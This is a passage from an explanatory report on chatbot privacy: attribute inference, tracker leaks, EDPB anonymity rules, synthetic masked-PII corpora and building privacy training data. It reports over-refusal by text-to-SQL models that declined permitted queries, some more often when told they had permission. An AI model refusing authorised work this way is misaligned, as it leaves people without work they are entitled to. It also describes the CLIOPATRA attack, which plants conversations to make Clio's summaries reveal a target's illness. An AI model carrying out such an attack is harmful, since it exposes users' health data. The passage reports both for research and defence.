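It guessed an average of nine attributes per conversation. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. A reader could therefore recover 33% of the full 21-attribute profile with first guesses and 41% with three. The 41% figure overstates what a reader can infer, because some attributes have very few possible values. For example, the distress score has only three levels, so three guesses are bound to include the right one.

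To check whether the invented conversations were realistic, Wang and colleagues compared them with transcripts of real counselling sessions. The number of attributes revealed was almost the same, at 9.03 per invented conversation and 9.11 per real one, but the mix of attributes was very different. The severity of depression came up in 86% of the invented conversations and 27% of the real ones. The person's sex was apparent in 25% of the invented conversations and 86% of the real ones, and age was also much rarer in the invented ones. The study therefore probably overstates how much a chat reveals about a user's mental health and understates how much it reveals about who the user is.

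The study's results show what someone else could learn if they got hold of a single conversation, or a good enough summary of it. The study doesn't measure leakage itself, because the chatbot never passed anything on, and a user who discusses her depression with the chatbot expects it to know about her condition.

### Leaks from the service around the model

Several developers produce such summaries to study how people use their chatbots. Anthropic's system, Clio (now called Anthropic Insights), uses one language model to describe each conversation without personal details. It then groups similar descriptions, drops groups that are too small, and has a larger model summarise the rest. A final model checks the summaries for identifying information.

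In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of this system on their own computers. Their attacker knows a few facts about the target, such as age, gender and a symptom, and wants to learn the person's illness. The attacker adds conversations that end up in the same group as the target's and influence the summary. The targets were invented patients, whose chats the researchers mixed with about 1,000 real ones from WildChat.

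The results depended heavily on the models inside the system. With Qwen models, the attack revealed the illness in up to 65% of target chats, and almost every illness it reported was correct. With Claude models, the best version of the attack succeeded in 39% of cases, including fallback guesses. A language model that guessed from the known facts alone was right in 22%. The attack also became much harder with more data. Among 100,000 chats, still far fewer than the millions Clio is meant for, it revealed the illness of only 2% of targets when the system used Claude, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. The final privacy check could also miss serious leaks.

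Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and described further safeguards it was exploring. In August 2026 it reported that testers in an outside audit of Clio could not re-identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider attackers who add conversations of their own. This worries them more now that Anthropic has given some outside researchers access to the system and published summaries. Both findings can be correct, because they concern different attackers. It is still disputed whether anyone could realistically insert enough conversations into a service as large as Claude.

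Chatbot web pages can also leak users' conversations to outside companies without any mistake by the language model. Jazlan and Vekaria had earlier found outside trackers on most of the 20 chatbots they tested, but they used only one prompt on each. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027) held several conversations on each of 42 platforms in May 2026 and recorded what the web pages sent to advertising and analytics companies. Twenty-five were general chatbots, and the others specialised in health, law or education. Twenty-one of the 42 sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent the user's prompts word for word.

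After the first message, many chatbots generate a short title for the conversation and use it as the title of the web page. Tracking scripts routinely read page titles. On a news site this reveals only the headline, but on a chatbot it might reveal a title like "Appealing a refused claim for bipolar treatment".

Many of the trackers could also find out whose conversation it was. Of the 13 general chatbots that sent conversation titles or prompts, 11 also sent the user's e-mail address to a tracker, sometimes in scrambled form. Eight of those sent the address and the title or prompt to the same company. One legal assistant sent the title and the e-mail address together to Meta and ByteDance. A health chatbot passed on a message about anxiety and trouble sleeping.

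The researchers accepted all cookie requests and used default settings, so a more careful user might reveal less. They also counted a small legal assistant the same as ChatGPT, so their count doesn't show how many people the leaks affect. ChatGPT and Grok both sent titles in the first round but had removed the trackers before a follow-up experiment.

Testing a model's answers would not reveal these leaks. A chatbot could withhold every improper detail in PrivacyLens, and its web page could still send Ruth's question to an advertiser.

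### When regulators treat a model as anonymous

For developers in Europe, the measurements also have legal consequences. If a model counts as anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself, even though it applied to the text used for training. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, set out a test in an opinion of December 2024. The EDPB (2024) rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous and asks regulators to judge each case. The model passes only if two things are both very unlikely:

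- someone extracts personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, including by methods that yield only probable answers;
- someone obtains such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

The EDPB opinion uses the word "insignificant", and regulators must consider all the means that the developer or others are reasonably likely to use. SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models*, a summary for lawyers, notes that the opinion lists possible ways to demonstrate anonymity but doesn't require any of them or present the list as complete.

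This makes the choice of attacker a legal question. Testing with ordinary prompts would not provide enough evidence, since the attack on ChatGPT was cheap enough to be within reasonable means. But the opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", and the same model can look safe or unsafe depending on the measure. A developer could cite the near-zero success rate that Luo and colleagues found without strong cues, while a regulator could cite the real phone numbers that turned up in lists in the same work. The test also covers only people in the training data. It does not cover the letter Ruth pasted this morning or a tracker that reads its title, though the GDPR applies to those separately.

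The opinion still appears to be the Board's test for models, but the guidance and law around it are changing. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) cover an earlier stage, recommending, for example, that developers exclude certain websites before collecting text and filter or pseudonymise the text afterwards. The EU is also revising the GDPR through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White reported in October 2026 that the member states want to keep the current definition of personal data and that the final text was still to be negotiated.

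A second draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), was open for comment until 30 October 2026 and could matter more for models. Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* explains that under this draft, the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify people. If regulators applied that to models, the insurer's model might be anonymous for a business that can only send it questions, but not for the insurer, which holds the weights and Ruth's original chat.

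## How masked PII corpora are made and what they contain

To train a model to handle details like Ruth's, or to build a tool that removes them, developers need many texts with the personal details already marked. Her insurer's support chats would be ideal, but publishing them would expose its customers. Most masked PII corpora therefore consist largely of invented text about fictional people.

### One record

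A record usually contains the original text, a masked copy, and a list of the details with their positions. In the format of Ai4Privacy, an organisation that publishes a long series of these corpora, an invented record about Ruth would look like this:

- Source text: Write to Ruth Pellow about the refund to account 30481177.
- Masked text: Write to [GIVENNAME_1] [SURNAME_1] about the refund to account [ACCOUNTNUM_1].

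| Value | Type label | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | GIVENNAME | 9 | 13 |
| Pellow | SURNAME | 14 | 20 |
| 30481177 | ACCOUNTNUM | 49 | 57 |

Character positions start at zero, and "end" is the position of the first character after the detail. The number in each placeholder distinguishes details of the same type, so a second customer's first name would become [GIVENNAME_2].

The record also gives the language, the country and a label for every token. B marks the first token of a personal detail, I marks a token that continues it, and O marks a token outside any personal detail. If a model splits the account number into three tokens, the first would be labeled B-ACCOUNTNUM and the other two I-ACCOUNTNUM. Detection tools learn from these labels, and the pair of texts can teach a chat model to do the masking itself.

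Small errors in character positions can spoil a record. The sample on Ai4Privacy's *PII Masking 400K and Below*, a web page about its early releases, lists a username at characters 12 to 25, but in the sentence shown the username runs from 9 to 22. A program using the listed positions would leave the first three characters of the username in the text and delete part of what follows. The sample is only an illustration, but the same shift in a training record would teach a detector to mark the wrong characters.

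### Real text with new details, or new text altogether

*SPY* (Savkin, Ionov and Konovalov, 2025) describes two ways to make such a corpus. The first is to replace each real detail in real text with a fake one. This keeps the character of real messages, but it requires finding every real detail first, and scrubbing tools such as Presidio miss many locations.

The second way is to write new text with placeholders and fill them with generated values. Savkin and colleagues did this in four steps, using the open model Llama 3 70B:

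1. The model wrote a legal question or a request for a medical consultation, from the point of view of a person with a given job and personality.
2. It added placeholders for the writer's own details. This took two rounds, because the model struggled to fit in many at once.
3. Faker, a free program that generates realistic names, addresses and numbers, supplied the values.
4. The model added details that had nothing to do with the writer, such as the web address of a legal team, which a good detector should leave alone.

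Labeling takes almost no work, since the developer inserted the details and knows where they are. But each further rewrite can damage the text. In the fourth step, the model dropped some of the writer's e-mail addresses from the legal questions, reducing the average from 1.15 to 0.86 per question.

Filling in placeholders can also produce nonsense when the generator chooses a value based on the type of detail but not the sentence around it. For example, one early record contains a request for an analysis of sales over the past "676.204.3259" months.

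### The Ai4Privacy series

The early Ai4Privacy corpora cover six languages. Three larger collections followed, which the organisation describes in *OpenPII 1M*, *PII Masking 2M European Release* and *PII Masking 3M Asia-Pacific Release*:

| Collection | Examples | Coverage | Types of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early series (five releases) | Over 400,000 in the largest | 6 languages | 17 in the 400K release, 54 in the 200K release |
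| OpenPII 1M | 1,428,143 | 23 languages | 19 |
| 2M European | Over 2 million | 32 locales | 98 |
| 3M Asia-Pacific | Over 3 million | 30 languages | 81 |

A locale is a language as used in one country, so the European collection does not cover more languages than the Asia-Pacific one. The names are also only a rough guide to size. On Hugging Face, where most developers download such data, the corpus named "65k" has 21,600 rows and the one named "300k" has 225,000.

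OpenPII 1M, the core of the European collection, has a Creative Commons licence (CC BY 4.0) that lets anyone use it, even commercially, if they credit the source. Its 19 types of personal information include names, contact details, dates, credit card numbers and government identity numbers. The European collection adds five specialised sets under a commercial licence. The health set has 24 types, including diagnoses, medication, test results and allergies, and the financial set covers banking and insurance.

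So a developer using only the free million examples would not find a label for a diagnosis, a bank account number or an insurance policy, the three details that Ruth most needs to protect. The older 400K release does label account numbers. Ai4Privacy offers a free 50-row preview of each paid set. Hugging Face also lists a later health set of 91,300 rows, with a 400-row preview.

Savkin and colleagues object that Ai4Privacy generates its data with proprietary algorithms, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how representative the data is. The objection has some merit, because buyers can't check how the sentences were generated, even though they can count the languages and PII types.

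Many of the early records already read like requests to an assistant. One is a request for a list of the documents needed for a divorce, and it names both spouses. Another is a request for a report on a savings account, and it includes the account number. A developer can easily use such records as sensitive queries, since they only need a good answer added. In most of them, though, the personal detail is incidental. A request for a visa checklist that names the applicant poses no privacy problem, and the right answer is the checklist.

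### Documents and phone calls

Ruth's details turn up in letters, support chats and phone calls, where a detector trained on single sentences may miss them. Several corpora imitate these longer texts. Gretel, a synthetic data company, has published one corpus of document excerpts from many industries and another of financial documents. Plushcap's *Gretel AI GLiNER Models for PII Detection* summarises the first, and Watson's *Gretel Unlocks PII Detection with Synthetic Financial Document Dataset* (2024) announced the second. *Nemotron PII*, by Steier, Manoel and colleagues (2025), describes a corpus that the chip maker NVIDIA released in October 2025. *DialogPII*, by Roller, Czehmann and colleagues (2026), covers spoken conversations.

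| Corpus | Contents | Size | Types of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gretel, general | Document excerpts in English | 60,000 rows | A wide range |
| Gretel, financial | 100 document formats in several languages | About 56,000 documents | 29 |
| Nemotron-PII | Forms, logs, e-mails and free text from over 50 industries | 100,000 records | Over 55 |
| SPY | Legal questions and medical consultations | 8,688 texts | 7 |
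| DialogPII | Conversations in 11 languages | 147 per language | 19 |

Nemotron-PII has the same open licence as OpenPII 1M, and its types include account numbers and medical record numbers. NVIDIA used it to train a detector, for which Steier and colleagues report a recall of 92% and an F1 score of 64%. Recall (R) is the share of the real details that the detector found. Precision (P) is the share of its finds that were real details, and F1 combines the two:

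F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A recall of 0.92 and an F1 of 0.64 imply a precision of about 0.49. The detector missed few personal details, but about half of what it flagged was not personal according to the test's labels. An insurer using it to clean support chats could lose a lot of harmless text.

DialogPII comes closest to Ruth's situation. In one of its eight scenarios, a patient phones her health insurer about a billing problem, and in another, a customer contacts an insurer about a policy. The other six are emergency calls, police reports, therapy sessions, group therapy, medical history interviews, and interviews with kidney transplant patients about a clinical AI system.

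Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the conversations in English, from prompts that specified the speakers' ages, jobs and personalities. It kept repeating the same names, places and turns of conversation, so Roller and colleagues set the conversations in different British cities and edited out the repetitions by hand. They then translated the conversations and adapted them to local places. They also turned each conversation into synthetic speech and had software transcribe it, because a detector for phone calls has to cope with transcription errors. The corpus contains 1,617 written conversations, but they derive from 147 English ones, so they are less varied than 1,617 separately written conversations would be.

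The 19 types include family relations, jobs and products, which many other corpora leave out, but there is no type for illnesses. If Ruth mentioned lithium on the phone, an annotator would label it as a product, because that type includes medication. "Bipolar disorder" would fit only under "miscellaneous", but that type is for characteristics that could uniquely identify someone, and thousands of people have the same diagnosis. Roller and colleagues say they covered indirect identifiers only in part, because annotators find them hard to label consistently.

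### A million invented lives

*Privasis*, by Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), is the largest of these corpora. Its 1.4 million records average 527 words and include medical histories, legal papers, bank letters and text messages. A typical record has about 39 marked attributes, and about a fifth of the records concern health.

Kim and colleagues generated documents without basing them on real ones. For each record, they drew a first name from a US government list of baby names, and a language model added an age, an ethnicity, contact details and a life event to make a profile. The model then suggested a type of document and a background, and wrote a first draft.

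First drafts tended to be bland, so the model revised each one up to three times. Repeated revision made the records more alike, which the researchers countered by scoring every new draft on two things:

S = α × Q + β × (V_new − V_old)

Q is another model's judgment of whether the new draft is more specific and realistic than the old one. V measures the variety in a sample of the finished records when the new draft is added. α and β set the relative weights of Q and V, and the new draft replaced the old one only if S was above 0.5.

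A language model asked to invent a person may instead reproduce a real one from its training data. To check for this, Kim and colleagues had a Gemini research tool search the web for 100 of the profiles. It returned several possible matches for 15 profiles, but the researchers found that all of them differed from the profile in age, sex or nationality. It reported an exact match for three profiles, but the ages and contact details were quite different. A GPT-5 search for 1,000 more profiles found no real people.

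This is good evidence that real people are rare in the corpus, but it can't rule them out. If 3 in every 1,000 profiles described someone real, a sample of 1,000 would include none of them about 5% of the time, and the whole corpus would contain over 4,000 such profiles. A web search would also fail to find a private person whose details had disappeared from the web.

### A small model that cleans text

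Kim and colleagues used part of the corpus to train a text cleaner. Each training example contains a record, an instruction and a cleaned version of the record. The instruction might be to delete the name of the clinic, change an exact date to "early March" and keep the city. To make the cleaned versions, the researchers split each record into short chunks, had a model find the relevant words in each chunk, and applied the same change everywhere.

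A record fails the test if any detail that should have been removed still appears word for word, or if another model can guess it from the cleaned text. It also fails if that model's guess is as close to the truth as its guess from the original, or if anything the instruction said to keep is missing. The ordinary test set has 1,042 records and the hard one has 1,149.

| Model | Removed all it should | Kept all it should | Full success | Full success, hard set |
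|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privasis cleaner (4 billion weights) | 72.8% | 98.7% | 72.5% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 74.6% | 93.6% | 70.3% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 73.9% | 92.7% | 70.1% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, before this training | 57.6% | 90.0% | 53.7% | 5.7% |

The cleaner is small enough to run on a user's own computer, so Ruth could clean her letter before sending it. It beat o3 and GPT-5 on the ordinary set because it left the rest of the text unchanged. It was slightly worse than either at removing the personal information it was supposed to remove, which matters more for privacy.

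The ordinary set also favours the cleaner because it contains only records that the researchers' own cleaning process handled perfectly, and the cleaner was trained on that process's output. On the hard set, which contains records where the process failed, GPT-5 did slightly better than the cleaner, and every model failed on at least 86% of records. Most failures were simple oversights. In about 65% of the cleaner's leaks on the ordinary set, the detail remained word for word.

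The gain over the untrained model is more convincing because both versions were evaluated on the same test. On a different collection, rewritten by people, the cleaner had a leak rate of 10%, the same as a model trained on that collection.

### Private phrases in real questions

Invented users' questions are only a language model's predictions of what people would ask. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Annotation of Privacy Information in User Interactions with Large Language Models*, instead labelled existing collections of chatbot conversations. They argue that the usual PII types fit chatbots poorly because a user who has logged in has already given the company a name, so what matters is what each message adds. For example, a user who asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her lithium reveals an illness without typing any identifier.

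GPT-4o first flagged the messages that revealed something new about the user or someone close to them. It then labelled the kinds of private information in those messages and merged duplicates, such as "hobby" and "interests and hobbies", into one list for the whole corpus. Using that list, it extracted the exact private phrases, discarded vague ones, and wrote a sentence about what each phrase revealed. The corpus contains 97,659 English queries with 85,320 private phrases, and 151,988 Chinese queries with 68,910.

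Zeng and colleagues used this data to train small models that could warn users before they send a message. A model with one billion weights trained on the data did better than a 72-billion-weight model that wasn't. The best model was right 87.6% of the time about whether a message revealed something private, but its F1 score was 74.3% for finding the private phrases and 44.7% for stating what they revealed.

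The labels leave out people with no evident connection to the user. If a recruiter asked a chatbot about Ruth's diagnosis, nothing in the message would be labeled private, because the diagnosis isn't the recruiter's. That makes sense for a tool that warns users about their own disclosures, but it makes the corpus less useful for teaching a model when to withhold information about other people.

### Errors in the labels

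A detector can only learn the formats and labels in its training data. *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models* (Singh and Narayanan, 2025) tested three popular detectors on 17,000 sentences containing 16 types of personal detail from several countries. Language models produced examples of each type and wrote sentences around them. Some sentences named the type, as in "Zip Code 209011", and others gave only the number.

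One of the detectors, Piiranha, was trained on Ai4Privacy data. Even in the plainest sentences, it flagged nothing in 22% of those that named the type of PII and 39% of those that didn't. The rate was 47% for sentences with passport numbers and 30% for those with bank account numbers, but under 1% for postcodes. Singh and Narayanan suspect that the training data has too few formats, since account numbers vary in length between banks.

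This is indirect evidence about the corpora. A detector may fail because of its design or its settings, and Starpii, the worst of the three, was built to search computer code. The figures probably also understate the problem, because they count only sentences in which a detector flagged nothing, and most sentences contained other personal details that it could flag while missing the chosen one. When the three detectors did find the chosen detail, they gave it the wrong type in 67% of cases. A wrong label still hides Ruth's account number, but a chat model would then be trained on text that has a date or a driving licence where an account number belonged.

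*A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025) checked the labels in the English training part of Ai4Privacy's 200k corpus, which has 29,908 records and 385,284 placeholders. It found 225 different tags, although Ai4Privacy lists only 54 types. Some were variants of the same type, such as [TEL] and [TEL_B], and a few, such as [XXXX], meant nothing. Simple pattern matching also found 1,150 labelling failures, mostly involving e-mail addresses. That is a small share of the placeholders, but pattern matching can catch errors only in details with a regular format, so it would miss a wrongly labelled name.

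OpenAI found labelling mistakes in the 300k corpus while using it to test Privacy Filter, its tool for detecting personal details. In *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) reviewed cases scored as errors. In many of them, the tool had found a real detail that the corpus left unlabelled, or had rightly ignored something that the corpus labelled as personal. The tool's F1 score was 96% with the original labels and 97.43% with corrected ones, according to Ai4Privacy's *Add data attribution section for AI transparency*, a proposed edit to the tool's download page.

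OpenAI claims the best result on this benchmark based on the corrected version. Reviewing only the tool's apparent errors tends to raise its score, because reviewers miss any mistake that the tool and the labels share. Still, the review shows that a detector scoring in the high nineties may be more accurate than the labels used to test it.

Careful human labelling would reduce such errors but not eliminate them. In *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025), trained annotators still chose the wrong types of PII and marked too much or too little text. They also struggled to distinguish two kinds of Amazon cloud access key, which few of them had seen before.

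### The same type, private or not

Even a correct type label isn't enough to determine whether a detail needs protection. Savkin and colleagues contrast the name on a credit card, which is private, with the name of the lead actress in *Titanic*, which is not. But the actress's name would also be private if it appeared on a hospital's list of psychiatric patients, so a list of famous people to leave unmasked would not be enough. *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025) makes the same point about addresses, which may belong to a person or to an organisation.

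Detectors that rely on type alone therefore mask far too much. On SPY's legal questions, Presidio found 79% of the names it should have, but only 18% of the names it flagged were private. A small model trained on SPY's medical texts found 93%, and 87% of the names it flagged were private. The same process had produced its training and test texts, which gave it an advantage, but the gap is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

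Under SPY's rule, details about the writer are private and everything else is public. This works for a question from one person, but in a contract it would leave the other party's phone number unmasked. *ReCoPII* (Lee, 2026) replaces that rule with one based on relationships. A language model identifies how each detail in a document relates to the people and organisations in it, and whether each relationship reveals something about an individual. A detail stays visible only if it has at least one relationship and none of them is private. In one document, this rule masks an employee's payroll account but leaves visible the company account that receives policyholders' premiums, although both have the same type label.

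Lee applied the two rules to the same Korean documents and had four people judge a sample from 300 pairs. They agreed with 88% of the details that Lee's rule left visible, compared with 26% for SPY's. The judges were unsure in about two fifths of cases and Lee counted those as disagreement, so the lower figure doesn't mean that SPY's rule was wrong about the other 74%. Three language models' answers to a similar question showed no significant difference between the two versions. The human judgments probably deserve more weight, because the judges assessed each detail without seeing how the corpus had labelled it.

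The new corpus has many private and public examples of some types of information, such as e-mail addresses (1,233 private and 1,653 public). But it has 2,667 private names and only 58 public ones, so a model trained on it would have few examples to learn from in distinguishing a public name, such as an actress's, from a private one, such as a patient's.

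## From a masked record to a sensitive query and a good answer

A masked corpus can teach a detector to find the personal details in a text. A chat model has to learn when to reveal those details, and masked records can't teach that because they contain no requests. To make privacy training data, a developer has to add a person's request and a reply for the model to imitate.

Suppose Ruth's insurer wants to teach its assistant to handle policy numbers without training it on customers' chats. It can take a masked record, add an invented policyholder, decide who is asking about her, write the requests and answers, check the results and set some aside for testing. This process combines steps documented by different projects, several of which start from something other than a masked corpus.

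### Filling in one record

The insurer needs a record whose details matter to a request, such as this one:

*[GIVENNAME_1] [SURNAME_1] called about policy [POLICYNUM_1]. We refused the claim for [TREATMENT_1] because the cover began on [DATE_1], after the diagnosis of [CONDITION_1] on [DATE_2].*

The free OpenPII 1M corpus has no labels for diagnoses or policy numbers, so the insurer would need a specialised corpus or labels of its own. The insurer then replaces each placeholder with an invented value, and these values must be consistent with each other. If a program draws the diagnosis date and the start date of the cover independently, the diagnosis will come after the cover starts about half the time, and the reason for the refusal will make no sense. Furukawa and Oprea dealt with a similar problem by matching each invented persona to a post that suited it.

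Stolte and Fetzer (2026), in *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity*, start from a form instead of a masked text. They needed German conversations in which a clinician asks a patient about sexually transmitted infections, each paired with the form the clinician would fill in. Real conversations like these are hard to obtain and too sensitive to share, so a language model filled in the forms, software rejected any with an invalid entry, and a different model wrote a conversation from each remaining form. As with the SPY corpus, nobody has to label the text afterwards.

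Their form has an entry, "not discussed", for subjects that don't come up, and the second model must not mention them. The insurer could do the same. Its completed record might describe Hilary Brandt, policy 4471908352, whose psychotherapy claim failed because she was diagnosed with depression on 14 January 2025, before her cover began on 1 March. If a request concerns only the policy number, the insurer would mark the diagnosis "not discussed". A simple search for the word "depression" would then show whether the request mentioned it by mistake.

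### One policy number, three people asking

The record alone doesn't determine the right answer, because that depends on who wants the number:

| Who is asking | Request | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilary Brandt, signed in to her account | Her policy number, for an appeal form | Gives the number | Refuses because policy numbers are personal data |
| A caller who claims to be from her bank | Her policy number, to "release a refund" | Gives no details, doesn't confirm that she is a customer, and suggests that the bank contact her | Gives the number, or refuses in words that confirm she has a policy |
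| A claims clerk whom the insurer's system has assigned to her appeal | Her policy number and the date her cover began | Gives both | Refuses, or adds unrelated details from her file |

Even if the caller really works for the bank, the answer would be the same, because a bank doesn't need a policy number to receive a refund. As with Ruth's prescription, whether to share the information depends on who receives it and on what terms. If the insurer wrote only examples with dishonest callers, the model could learn that policy numbers are always secret. PrivacyLens documents this step carefully, but all 493 of its situations are improper, so the insurer would have to write the proper ones itself.

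The examples must also show the model where to find evidence of who is asking. If the clerk's example is just a message that begins "I'm a claims clerk", the model learns to believe anyone who types those words. The insurer should put the clerk's status in the operator's instructions, which customers can't edit. It should also add an example in which a stranger makes the same claim in a message and the model refuses.

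### Writing down the intended behaviour

Two people filling in that table might disagree about some answers, so a developer needs a written standard. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it made the revision because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new version is therefore based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

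According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following the relevant social and professional norms, which is close to contextual integrity. A new subsection explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. Under the Spec, OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

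An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2025, had a more specific rule about personal data. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, summarised sensitive personal data as "restricted content", which the model could transform but should not produce. The model could translate the letter that Ruth pasted, including the policy number, but not supply a stranger's number. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar in philosophy and practice, so a rule of this kind probably remains.

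These principles support the answers about Hilary Brandt. The insurer's statement that a clerk is authorised carries more weight than a caller's claim, and professional norms in insurance allow the clerk to see the file. The principles don't settle harder cases. If Hilary's husband writes from her account and says so, the norms of their marriage may conflict with those of the insurer. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Privacy training data can have the same fault if every improper request comes from an obvious fraudster.

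The Spec sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the company's caveat that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Refusing people who have permission

A model trained to be careful may refuse legitimate requests as well as fraudulent ones. In *Text-to-Refused-SQL*, Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2025) measured this over-refusal in models that translate plain questions into SQL, the language for querying databases. They built 319 databases by collecting popular health datasets from the website Kaggle and having a language model add columns for personal details such as e-mail addresses. The same model then wrote 15 questions for each database. Five needed no personal data, five asked for identifying details, and five combined identifying details with sensitive ones, such as a request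 for the e-mail addresses of all patients with heart disease.

Writing the SQL discloses nothing by itself. Whoever runs it gets only the data they have permission to see in the database, so Sullutrone and colleagues counted every refusal as a mistake.

Three of the seven models, Phi-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini, refused less than 1% of questions in every setting. Llama 2 refused an average of 6% of questions when instructed to be helpful and 78% when the instructions also stressed ethics and safety. Under the stricter instructions, it even refused 58% of questions that needed no personal data, apparently because the database had columns for such data. The newer Llama models refused far less often, with Llama 3 at 18% and Llama 3.1 at 9% in the hardest setting without sample data.

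These rates overstate how often a user would be refused, because the researchers asked each question five times and counted it as refused if the model declined even once. If the attempts were independent, a rate of 9% would mean the model refused about 2% of attempts.

Telling the models that they had permission to use the data more than doubled refusals in almost all settings for the models that refused noticeably, and Llama 3's refusal rate reached 40%. Sullutrone and colleagues suspect that the models misclassified the statement as an attempt to get around their safety training. But the statement also included an instruction not to refuse "due to data sensitivity concerns", which resembles wording that attackers use. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of having permission from the effect of that instruction.

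All seven models date from 2023 to early 2025, but the result still matters for how the insurer writes its examples. Some examples should pair an ordinary statement of authority, such as "the user is the clerk assigned to this appeal", with an ordinary answer. Otherwise the model may learn to treat any mention of permission as a warning sign.

### Requests that do not all sound alike

The insurer now needs many versions of each request. If it keeps asking a language model for a realistic phone call from a fake bank, it will get small variations on one call. A model trained on these calls may learn to recognise only that script, and a fraudster who departs from it could get the number.

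Stolte and Fetzer had this problem with their medical conversations. They solved it by drawing new instructions for each conversation from seven conversation types, seven styles, nine patient profiles, three levels of health knowledge, six structures and five settings. They also drew a patient from eight personas and a clinician from five, and had software plan the order of topics. One prompt, for instance, specified a hesitant patient with a Berlin accent who gradually opens up to a calm, efficient doctor.

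Counting the possible combinations says little about the result. The fields of the medical form alone allow almost 10²⁰ combinations, but changing a patient's age doesn't make a conversation feel different. Stolte and Fetzer therefore measured the variety in the finished text. They converted each conversation into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the participation ratio of the whole set:

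PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is how much the conversations vary in direction i. The ratio is 1 if they vary in only one direction and k if they vary equally in k directions. With 90% of the variation in one direction and 10% in another, the ratio is 1 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2, so the second direction adds little to it.

An early batch of 51 conversations, written without the extra instructions, had a ratio of 9.2. Samples of the same size from the later batch averaged 23.3, close to the 24.3 for a collection of real doctor-patient conversations. The real conversations are in English and much shorter, and correcting for length can reverse the ranking, so the comparison shows only that the invented conversations were not much less varied than the real ones.

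The variety also seemed to help in training. Stolte and Fetzer fine-tuned an open model with eight billion weights to fill in the form from a conversation, and tested it on 28 generated scripts that people had acted out. It filled in 52.5% of the fields correctly before training, 57.5% after training on the early batch and 64.8% after training on 51 of the later conversations. The early batch used an older version of the form, so some of the difference may come from the form, not the variety. They also trained only one model on each batch. Still, the method costs less than a cent per conversation, which is cheap enough to try.

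### Pairing a good answer with a bad one

Supervised fine-tuning needs only a good answer to each request, but preference training also needs a worse one. *Classifier-free guidance in LLMs Safety* (Smirnov, 2024) describes how to make both from replies that contain personal details. The work won second prize in a privacy competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference. The organisers fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on conversations full of personal details, and competitors had to stop it from revealing any of them, even to attackers who had the scrubbed conversations.

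Smirnov used the assistant's original replies as the bad answers. To get good ones, Smirnov instructed GPT-4o mini and another copy of Llama 3 to continue the same conversations while avoiding personal data. A program that recognises names, places and similar items then discarded any new reply that still contained personal details. Training made the remaining replies more likely and the originals less likely.

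In 50 test conversations, the number of personal details in the model's replies fell from 246 to 4 after two passes through the training data, then rose to 11 after three. Accuracy on a general knowledge test went from 42.9% to 45.7% after two passes. These scores are consistent with a test of only 70 questions, where the rise would be two more correct answers, so the test can rule out only serious damage to the model's general knowledge.

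The filter ignored anything that the program labelled as a date, a product or a number, so it could miss policy numbers. If the program labelled 4471908352 as a number, a reply that disclosed it could have entered the training data as a good answer. The test used the same filter, so it would have missed the leak too.

Some of the training examples began in the middle of a reply, occasionally after the assistant had already written a personal detail, and these proved useful. Smirnov trained one model on 2,765 pairs from GPT-4o mini and another on the same number from Llama 3, whose pairs more often began mid-reply. After one pass, the first model revealed 35 details and the second revealed 3. After three passes, the gap had narrowed to 38 and 20. Such examples could teach the insurer's model to stop even after it has written "Hilary Brandt's policy number is".

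Smirnov also trained the model under two opposite instructions. When told not to provide personal data, it learned to prefer the clean reply, and when told to share personal data, it learned to prefer the original one. At each token of a new reply, the system can compare the model's predictions under the two instructions and exaggerate the difference:

log P = log P_share + γ (log P_protect − log P_share)

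With γ at 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction under the protective instruction, and a larger γ pushes the model further away from sharing. High values made the grammar worse because the formula could make a very unlikely token likely. Smirnov fixed this by subtracting probabilities instead of their logarithms. The fixed version reduced the number of details in 50 conversations from 11 to 3, but in 150 conversations only from 27 to 19. If the larger sample includes the smaller one, the number of details in the other 100 conversations did not change.

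The bigger problem for the insurer is that the competition rewarded replies without personal details no matter who was asking, so a perfect entry would never tell Hilary Brandt her own policy number. The insurer can use the same method, but when she is signed in, it has to mark the reply with her number as the good answer and the one without it as the bad answer.

### Queries that all call for refusal

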